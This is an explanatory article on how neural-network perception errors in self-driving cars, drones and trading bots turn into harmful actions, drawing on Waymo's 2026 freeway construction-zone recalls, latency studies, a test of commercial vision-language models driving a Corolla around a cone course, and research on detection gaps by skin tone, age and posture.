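# How errors in deep-learning perception lead to harmful actions in self-driving cars, drones and trading bots

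## From sensor data to action in cars, drones and trading software

Self-driving cars, autonomous drones and automated trading programs turn raw input into action, often before a person could check the result. A car gets its input from cameras and other sensors, a drone from a camera and navigation instruments, and a trading program from prices, orders and news. Each system begins with perception, the step that turns raw input into a description of the world that software can act on. Engineers now use neural networks for much of this work. A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

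A network's mistake causes harm only when later software acts on it by steering a car, making a drone climb or buying an asset. It therefore helps to follow one decision through each system from start to finish.

### One decision in each system

Waymo's robotaxis have three main kinds of sensor, and the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each contributes. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives the shape and position of objects. Cameras pick up lettering and colours, including the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust.

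A network combines these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size. A single snapshot does not show motion, so tracking software links detections of the same object over time into a track that gives its speed and direction. In the classical sequence described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a prediction module then extends each track several seconds into the future, the planner chooses a path that stays clear of the predicted ones, and a controller converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no track or predicted path for them, so the planner does not account for them and the car may not brake.

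A drone has a harder time just knowing where it is. The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a standard method called an extended Kalman filter, which contains no neural network. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and from these the filter predicts the drone's new position, speed and tilt. Satellite positioning, a barometer serving as altimeter, a range finder or a camera then supply corrections. Reduced to one dimension the rule is

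new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the measurement becomes more trustworthy relative to the prediction. With a predicted height of 20 metres, a barometer reading of 21 and K = 0.2, the new estimate is 20.2 metres. A controller compares the estimate with the intended flight path and sets the motor speeds.

Drones use deep learning when they navigate by camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in 2025 using a single camera and motion sensors. One network marks the pixels that belong to a racing gate. Software compares those pixels with the gate's known size and place on the course to correct the drone's position estimate. A second, very small network turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. If the first network marks the wrong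 pixels, the position estimate can be wrong, and the second network can then send the wrong commands to the motors.

Perception is less obvious in a trading bot than in a car or drone. The bot's main input is the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell an asset at each price. According to *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025), the order book is now the predominant mechanism for setting prices on major exchanges. Its numbers are exact, but the bot still has to infer what they mean, such as whether a large number of buy orders reflects real demand. If the bot also reads news, it has to infer whether a headline is good for a company. A network takes recent states of the book, or the text of the news, and outputs probabilities that the price will rise, fall or stay the same. A trading rule turns those probabilities into an order with a size and a price limit.

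A trading bot's perception is mostly forecasting, and the facts that would confirm or refute a forecast don't exist yet when the bot makes it. These forecasts are also much less accurate than anyone would accept in a car. The comparison of order-book forecasters in *TensorLOB* (2026) includes scores from about 39 to 78 out of 100. Even a bot that works as designed is often wrong, and its owners rely on making a net profit over many trades.

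### Learning from examples, and deciding what counts as a detection

To train a pedestrian detector, people label a large set of images, typically by drawing a box around each pedestrian. The network processes an image and outputs a score for each candidate region. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the label. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the score the network gave to the correct answer. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training software calculates how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the loss and shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole set of images many times.

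The labels can come from the recorded data itself instead of from annotators. A network that imitates drivers uses the driver's next action as the label, and one that forecasts market prices uses the price a few seconds or minutes later.

In use, the network attaches a confidence score to every possible object, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a detection threshold, and the system reports only what scores above it. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is there. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is not. Take a made-up detector that examines 1,000 image regions, of which 100 contain a pedestrian:

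| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 3 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better network or better input. They can also require a detection in several successive frames before the car reacts, which removes many false alarms but delays the reaction.

Where the threshold belongs depends on what each error costs. If a score p really is the probability that a pedestrian is present, braking is the better choice when p exceeds

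cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.01. A network's raw scores are unreliable estimates of this probability, because they often do not match real frequencies and a network can give a high score to something absurd.

For a trading bot, by contrast, a false alarm is usually worse than a missed opportunity, because it loses actual money rather than a possible profit. The bot can therefore be set with a high threshold for trading, so that it stays out of the market when its predictions are uncertain. A moving car has no such neutral option, since continuing at the same speed is also an action.

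### Modular and end-to-end designs

The car described above is modular, with separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can inspect what passes between the parts, which makes faults easier to find. But each part mostly uses the previous one's output without checking it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information is also lost between parts, because a detector typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. For example, a plain count of misses gives a distant parked car the same weight as a child in the road.

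An end-to-end design trains one system to go from sensor data to driving commands. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989 with 29 units in its middle layer, which turned a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse laser range image into a steering direction. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now pursue far larger versions. Waymo objects that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end network reaches its decisions, and it runs separate software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

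The two camps are closer than this sounds. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports this. It describes a model in which corrections flow back through the whole model during training, but which still produces an explicit list of objects that other software can check. Drone researchers also use the term loosely. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) classes a network that steadied a quadrotor thrown upside down at 5 metres per second as end-to-end, although the network received the drone's estimated state and no camera images.

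It is still unclear which design is safer. Waymo has the most driverless experience to support its view, but it also has a commercial interest in that view. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) concludes that Waymo's record does not settle the debate.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Driving automation is also classified by who is responsible for the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE, defines six levels, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA explains in terms of who drives and who monitors. At Levels 0 to 2 the person does both, even when a Level 2 system is steering, accelerating and braking at once. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives without that backup inside a limited area, as robotaxis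 do. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere and in any conditions. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment.

The levels define the roles of the driver and the system, and are a poor guide to how well the system drives. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car could run similar networks and make the same mistake. An attentive driver may catch it in the Level 2 car, but the Level 4 car has to rely on the rest of its system.

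### Time to correct an error, and what stopping means

Latency is the time between an event and the system's response to it. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings from a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The system took 522 milliseconds on average to get from perception to decision, and more than 1,037 milliseconds in the slowest one per cent of cases. At 40 miles per hour, the vehicle would travel about 9 metres in the average case and more than 18 metres in the slowest cases before the brakes began to act. Its lidar completed ten scans a second, so if the system missed a pedestrian in three successive scans, the vehicle would travel about another 5 metres.

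Performance can also drop suddenly as delay grows. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests that added an artificial delay to driving networks. With up to 100 milliseconds added, the networks completed at least 91 per cent of routes. At 200 milliseconds they completed at most 8 per cent, and collision rates reached 83 to 100 per cent. The sharp drop near 150 milliseconds is specific to those networks and routes, and another car would have its own threshold.

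Racing drones have tighter margins. The vision software in *On Your Own* (2025) takes just under 30 milliseconds to process each image. At 100 kilometres per hour, the top speed of the Abu Dhabi winner, a drone travels 0.8 metres in that time, towards a gate with a 1.5-metre opening. Using a single end-to-end network does not automatically remove the delay. *Agile in the Face of Delay* (2025) notes that many end-to-end systems update their decisions only when a new sensor frame arrives.

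Some trading bots respond in microseconds, while others hold an asset for days. In either case, a completed trade normally cannot be cancelled, so correcting it means making the opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers.

The systems also differ in what they can do once something is clearly wrong. A car can brake to a stop and stay there without further control, though stopping in a live traffic lane can be dangerous. A drone has to keep flying or come down. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the options in rising order of severity: hover, fly home, land, stop the motors, or shut down all flight control and perhaps release a parachute. Flying home requires a valid global position and landing normally requires at least a local one, so the fault that triggers either manoeuvre may also make it impossible. A multicopter with no position estimate simply descends.

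A trading bot can cancel its open orders within moments and stop sending new ones. But the positions it has already taken, including short sales, stay open and keep gaining or losing value after the software stops.

### How networks fail, and what is not their fault

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, connect five weaknesses of driving networks to specific hazards:

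- Lack of generalization: the network fails to detect an object in conditions absent from its training data (a case of distribution shift), and the car hits it.
- Lack of efficiency: the network needs so much computation that its output arrives too late for braking or steering.
- Lack of explainability: engineers cannot trace how the network reached its output, so a fault survives testing.
- Lack of plausibility: the network reports something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and the car swerves or brakes for nothing.
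- Lack of robustness: a small change to the input, possibly a deliberate one, flips the result. A sticker on a vehicle might make the network classify it as empty road.

The assessment rates accidental failures by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still recover, and it rates attacks by impact and feasibility. It ranks generalization and robustness as the most serious concerns and implausible output as a fairly low safety risk, partly because a driver may have time to regain control. These ratings are the researchers' informed judgement, not based on incident data, and cover only camera perception in cars at Levels 3 and 4. The list of possible failures is still useful, and most of it also applies to drones and trading bots.

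Even the list can mislead if every late or wrong action is counted as a neural network failure. In He and Shi's vehicle, passing messages between programs took about 369 of the 522 milliseconds. In the planning stage, it took 112 of 119 milliseconds. A crash caused by that delay would look like the result of slow AI, although ordinary software would be the cause.

Planning errors are also often confused with perception errors. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the US National Transportation Safety Board reports that its investigations found experimental automated cars weak at both detecting hazards and predicting how other road users will move. If a car detects a cyclist but wrongly predicts that the cyclist will turn, the error is in prediction. In a modular car, investigators can usually tell the two kinds of error apart by checking whether the cyclist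 appears in the logged object list. A pure end-to-end network may leave no such list to check.

A drone may fail because of a simple instrument, such as a drifting barometer, with no deep learning involved. According to PX4, running a single copy of its position filter protects against the loss of some sensor data but not against data too inaccurate for the filter to absorb. Bahnam and colleagues report that errors in camera-based position estimates occasionally caused crashes. Their most reliable controller, however, completed 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and most of its mishaps came from hardware or development work. In trading, a bot may forecast the price correctly but send the same order a thousand times because of a coding mistake.

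## Scenes missing from the training data

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner rank poor generalization among the most serious weaknesses of driving networks. Its usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The surroundings may change, as when a car trained in Phoenix starts driving in a city with trams. Familiar objects may also become more or less common. For example, cyclists might appear in 1 per cent of the image regions a detector trains on, but in 10 per cent of those in a new city. If cyclists look the same in both places, a region that correctly scored 0.5 in training should score about 0.92 in the new city. The network still gives it 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.6 the system misses a probable cyclist.

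Sometimes the meaning of a scene changes while its appearance hardly does. For example, the painted lane on a freeway shows a car where to drive until a road crew sets out a line of cones. Drones and trading bots also face distribution shift, since a racing drone may encounter gates of an unfamiliar design and markets keep changing after training ends.

### The long tail

Most driving consists of a few kinds of scene, such as following another car or waiting at a light. There are also a very large number of rare kinds, which engineers call the long tail. Developers collect training scenes largely by recording ordinary driving, so the training data leaves out many of the rare kinds.

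Suppose a scene occurs on average once per 10 million kilometres, and each encounter is independent of the others. The probability that a 10-million-kilometre log contains no example is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−1 ≈ 0.37.

For a log of any length d and a scene that occurs once per m kilometres, the probability is about e^(−d/m).

| Length of log | Average number of examples | Chance of having none |
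|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million km | 1 | 37% |
| 30 million km | 3 | 5% |
| 100 million km | 10 | 0.005% |

Missing one kind of rare scene would matter little, but missing many kinds would lead to frequent encounters with unfamiliar scenes. If there were 1,000 kinds, each occurring on average once every 10 million kilometres, a 10-million-kilometre log would miss about 368 of them. Cars in use would then meet one of the missing kinds about every 27,000 kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would have about seven such encounters daily. Doubling the length of the log would cut that to fewer than three.

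There may be more kinds of rare scene than that, each occurring less often. If there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion kilometres, rare scenes as a whole would be as common as before, but the same log would miss 99 per cent of the kinds. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles (about 320 million kilometres) without a human driver. That distance should include about 32 examples of a kind of scene that occurs once per 10 million kilometres, but there is a 72 per cent chance that it includes no example of a given kind that occurs once per billion.

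Real encounters are not independent, so the distance driven overstates how varied the recorded scenes are. Roadworks may stay on one stretch of freeway for weeks, for example, and cars that pass them every night collect hundreds of recordings of a single layout, while a log from another city contains none.

A scene that appears in the log may still have little influence on training if it is rare. If a network gives the correct answer a score of only 0.01, the loss for that image is 4.6. If the image is one in a million, it adds less than 0.000005 to the average loss, so the network can do almost perfectly on average and still fail on that image. Developers can counter this by showing the network rare images more often, if they know which images to pick.

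### Why the network still gives a confident answer

A network has no built-in way to decline a question. Many classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of category i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories.

A classifier with two categories, "open lane" and "closed lane", converts raw scores of 4 and 1 into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so none is left for the possibility that the scene is unlike anything in the training data. If a lorry has spilled mattresses across the lane, the classifier must still split all the probability between those two categories.

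A network can also be more confident about a strange scene than a familiar one. In the simplest case, each raw score is a weighted sum of features that the network finds in the image, such as edges, colours and textures. An odd scene may contain those features in unusual strength. If the scores are 4 for "open lane" and 1 for the alternative, doubling every feature makes them 8 and 2. The probability of "open lane" then rises from 0.95 to 0.998, although there is no better evidence that the lane is open. Training does not correct this, because the loss rewards confidence on training images and does not penalise it on any others.

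A detector can miss an unfamiliar object entirely. During training, it learns to treat everything without a label as background, so an unfamiliar object may score low in every category and fall below the detection threshold. The planner then receives the same object list as it would for an empty road. Lidar can still pick up a solid obstacle that the network cannot classify. A closed lane is harder to detect because it may be physically clear for hundreds of metres, so the car has to interpret the cones and signs.

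### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo described the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its safety defect report to the regulator, NHTSA. On 11 April a Waymo in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered a freeway construction zone. This happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

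On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" as it neared a lane merge (Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver.

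Waymo said the system failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception error, but the second is a planning error, which a car can make even when it perceives the road perfectly.

A car may enter a closed lane because its planner penalises this too lightly or because its perception system misses the closure, and the two faults need different fixes. Take a made-up example in which the planner picks the option with the lower expected penalty. Staying in lane carries a 20 per cent chance of a conflict with a merging truck, which has a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is 20. The perception system estimates a 99 per cent chance that the next lane is closed, but the designers have set the penalty for entering a closed lane at only 10. Entering therefore has an expected penalty of 9.9, and the planner chooses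 it even though the closure was detected. Raising the penalty for entry to 50 solves this problem. If the perception system estimated only a 2 per cent chance of closure, the expected penalty for entering would be just 1 even after that change, so the car would need better perception.

For the six Phoenix entries, Waymo described only missed signs. It did not say how many of the seven Bay Area entries had each of the two causes, so outsiders cannot tell how many were perception errors. Waymo also did not blame its training data. Too few examples of coned-off freeway lanes could plausibly explain the recognition failures, and the wrong priorities too if the planner learned them from examples, but this is an inference. Waymo's flooded-road recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and school-bus recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) also involved cars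 that detected the hazard and then responded wrongly.

The June software addressed both causes. In the amended recall report of 2 July, Waymo said that it had improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. The cars would also slow down if they detected that they might already be inside a zone, which limits the harm when the other two changes fail. Outside the software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and made more use of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car. It began updating cars on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

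Waymos began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the November recall documents that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, singled out an incident in which three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates it to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which would fit the three incidents on 9 November.

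The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. A rolling police roadblock is plausibly the kind of rare scene that training data lacks, but the published accounts do not establish whether the car failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and responded badly.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In a statement carried by ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly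 entered zones with workers and equipment. It told KQED that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, a requirement that covers both perception and planning.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In effect, the company narrowed its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate.

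Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that problem on 6 November. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system.

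Waymo reported at least 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the June software, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. Without the number of freeway kilometres in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell. The software may have handled the layouts seen in spring but failed on others, as the long tail would suggest, or the planner's priorities may still have been wrong. The remedy was not good enough for Waymo to keep its cars on freeways.

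Waymo told reporters that none of the autumn closed-lane events caused a collision or injury, but 11 events are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each independently had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 11 events. Events that were not independent, such as a dozen cars following one another into the same empty lane, would be even weaker evidence of safety.

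### Collecting, simulating and borrowing experience

The most direct fix is to seek out the missing scenes. If a scene occurs once per 10 million kilometres, ordinary driving yields about ten examples in 100 million kilometres. A test car can record ten lane closures in one night by driving past known ones. Waymo can still do this, as Potter reports that it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But targeted collection only works for scenes that someone has thought of, and Waymo's search for closed lanes became urgent after its cars had driven into them.

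Once developers know about a scene, they can simulate thousands of versions of it, moving the cones, adding a merging truck or changing the truck's speed. Simulation suits priority errors especially well, since nobody would stage a near-collision beside real workers. Waymo's 2025 account of its driving AI describes a loop in which one model flags poor driving in the fleet's logs and a simulator tests improved behaviour. The company had such a process before the first freeway entries, so having one was not enough to prevent them.

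Simulators also leave out some of a real car's behaviour. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, measured how a real Toyota Corolla responded to computer commands. When the car was rolling, its steering wheel took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90 per cent of a requested change. From a standstill it took 4.0 seconds, because the steering motor turned the wheel only once the car moved. On one start, the car reached 2.8 metres per second when the computer had requested 1 metre per second. A planner trained in a simulator without these quirks could learn to turn too late.

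Large pretrained models offer a third source of experience. Their developers train them on huge collections of text and images, which include roadworks, warning signs and accidents that a driving log may lack. Such a model might read the words on a ramp-closure sign even if no car in the fleet had ever passed one. Waymo says it has adapted Google's Gemini model to help with rare scenes. Its example, which illustrates the design and is not a test result, is a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the model could advise another route.

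### General-purpose models on a cone course

*DrivingBench*, from September 2026, tested how well models can drive using general knowledge, without any such adaptation. Ramabadran and colleagues had four commercial vision-language models, which take images and text as input, drive the Corolla in a parking lot. Cones marked a 127-metre course with three turns and a finishing area. Each model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop. The car kept moving while the model generated its next command, and a safety driver sat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could learn from its failures.

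| Model | Share of course completed, by attempt | Median time to issue a movement command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra succeeded in only one of 11 attempts, reaching the finishing area 4 minutes 44 seconds after its first command. The researchers expect a person to drive the same course in well under a minute. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking.

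In eight attempts the model misread the cone boundary at the first turn. It detected the cones, which were visible in the images, but misidentified which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. Sol treated colour as marking the side and confidently described the car as "centered between the near green-left and red-right cones" shortly before driving over the line. Some of Waymo's cars may have made a similar error when they drove between cones into a closed lane, although Waymo's system has far more driving experience and the published evidence is inconclusive.

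The two failed attempts that got furthest went wrong in planning. On its first try, Astra read the course roughly correctly but sped up too soon and left no room for a right turn. On its third try, Fable chose much too gentle a turn and sent the command 20 seconds after its last image. Delay and limited steering made both mistakes harder to correct. The Corolla needed a turning radius of about 16 metres at its typical steering angle.

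These results are weak evidence of any one model's success rate, because each model had a single trial and its attempts were not independent. The progress scores also depend on how far the car may stray from the centre of the course. Ramabadran and colleagues allowed 4 metres. With a limit of 3 metres, Astra's first score would drop from 49 to 17 per cent, though its second attempt would still count as a finish.

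Practice helped two of the models. After its first failure, Astra planned to drive more slowly near bends, then requested images 33 times instead of 13 and completed the course. Fable worked out which side of the diagonal line to drive on and got past the first turn. Sol also diagnosed its mistake correctly and stated at the start of its third attempt that it would ignore cone colour, but it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before.

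## Biased training samples and unequal errors

A network can also do badly on groups that are scarce or poorly labelled in its training data. As with rare scenes, a good average score can hide this. A detector that finds 97 per cent of pedestrians in nine-tenths of cases and 77 per cent in the remaining tenth has an average of

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%.

The tenth of cases with the weakest results could be children, unlit streets or, for a trading bot, the months when the market fell. The average can improve while this group's results get worse. If detection rises to 99 per cent for the other nine-tenths and falls to 70 per cent for this group, the new average is 96.1 per cent.

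### Where unequal errors come from

The simplest cause of unequal errors is under-representation. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, examined more than 90,000 people in six widely used driving datasets. On average, about 1 per cent were children under 14, and less than 1 per cent were wheelchair users. Training to lower the average loss can raise the loss for a group this small. If children are 1 per cent of the examples, a change that lowers the loss by 0.02 for each adult and raises it by 1 for each child still lowers the average by about 0.01. A drone could similarly be worse at detecting people from above if its training images showed them mostly from street level.

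Labelling bias arises when annotators make more mistakes on some groups, or follow different rules for them. If annotators overlook people in dark clothes at night, the network learns to treat such people as background. Annotators' mistakes also affect fairness tests, which rely on labels of each person's group. When five annotators labelled the same people for Fernández Llorca and colleagues, they disagreed about sex in 14 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and about skin tone in 12 to 32 per cent. In many of these cases, some annotators had simply marked the answer as unclear.

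In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the object. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to look for the stripes and miss someone crossing elsewhere. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, found a possible case in an image classifier they tested on celebrity portraits. It misclassified roughly 5 per cent of all portraits, but 69 per cent of those showing women in hats. It often labelled people in hats as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object.

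Each cause needs its own remedy. More images of pedestrians help with under-representation, but they won't stop a model from relying on zebra crossings to recognise pedestrians if the new images also show everyone on crossings.

### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) did an early study of skin tone and pedestrian detection, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, a collection of US street images. Among the pedestrians they could classify in its training set, about 3.5 times as many had lighter skin as darker skin. They scored eight pretrained models by average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across many thresholds.

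The result depended on how accurately a model had to place its box around the person. The usual measure is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width scores 0.67, which counts as a detection if the required score is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75. At the 0.75 threshold, the models averaged 67.1 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. At 0.5, they averaged 92.0 and 91.4 per cent. The models therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box could still give a planner the wrong position for a person.

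Even the strict gap is uncertain, because the test included only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that sampling error could be as large as 8 points for the lighter group and 17 for the darker one. The gap remained when they excluded partly hidden people. It reversed in the night images, but those included only 15 darker-skinned people. In one model, tripling the weight of darker-skinned examples in training raised that group's strict score from 53.5 to 58.3 and the lighter group's from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

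*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test, in which eight detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1 per cent of lighter-skinned ones. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the 7.5-point gap. Across the other six, the average gap was 0.2 points, and three of them did slightly better on darker-skinned people.

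The gap nearly disappeared in the revised paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. YOLOX's miss rate for darker-skinned pedestrians fell from 39 per cent in the original to between 2 and 5 per cent, depending on image contrast, which was close to its rate for lighter-skinned people. The average gap across all eight detectors was below 1 percentage point at every contrast level, so the original figure of 7.5 points has little support. The study also took its skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues, so its test is not independent of theirs.

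Skin tone may still matter in combination with other conditions. Gannamaneni and colleagues, also using BDD100K, looked for the groups of pedestrians that a detector handled worst. The detector missed about 6 per cent of pedestrians overall but 22 per cent of its worst group, which made up 14 per cent of the sample. The descriptions of its weak groups repeatedly involved skin colour, clothing colour and being partly hidden, so the search cannot isolate the effect of skin colour. The group labels also came from another AI model. When checked by hand, its "dark skin" label was right 82 per cent of the time on BDD100K but only 55 per cent on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes.

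### Age, sex and lighting

The evidence on children is much more consistent. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that leading methods did clearly worse on children. Li and colleagues found the same for all eight of their detectors. Their 2023 paper gives these average miss rates:

| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% | 26.9% |
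| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% | 46.6% |
| Men and boys | 20.2% | 36.6% | 23.2% |
| Women and girls | 20.0% | 40.1% | 24.3% |

The gap between adults and children is 22 points by day and 27 at night, but only 20 across all images. The overall gap is smaller because about a quarter of the adults appear in night images but only an eighth of the children do, so the children had better light on average. The difference between the sexes appears only at night, so a daytime test would have missed it.

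The age gap remained after the revision, at about 21 points in dry weather and 22 in rain. Pedestrians' size in the image probably explains part of it, since children take up fewer pixels and the pedestrians that the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. To check whether the scarcity of children had distorted the result, the researchers removed up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test images, and the gap remained. The check doesn't show whether training on more children would help, because it left the training data unchanged.

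In a newer and much larger test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared miss rates by posture. With a detection threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5 per cent. The detectors missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 3 percentage points more often than people facing the camera and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. People with their legs together, typically standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people who appeared to be walking. All these gaps remained when the researchers kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so size in the image does not explain them.

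Scarcity does not explain every gap either. The detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common in these images. Extra training can also widen some gaps. After additional training on pedestrian images, one general-purpose detector had a smaller gap between standing and walking people, but its gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

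### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Some cars brake less reliably for pedestrians wearing clothing meant to make them easier to see. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) reports tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 models by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. Each car drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show how a walking person's limbs move. Lamps provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing, and the US government recommends 20.

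The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down in any lighting. According to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025), the Honda also hit the mannequin in the reflective jacket every time. The Subaru's only collision was with the mannequin wearing the strips at 10 lux, and the car had slowed by more than 80 per cent before impact.

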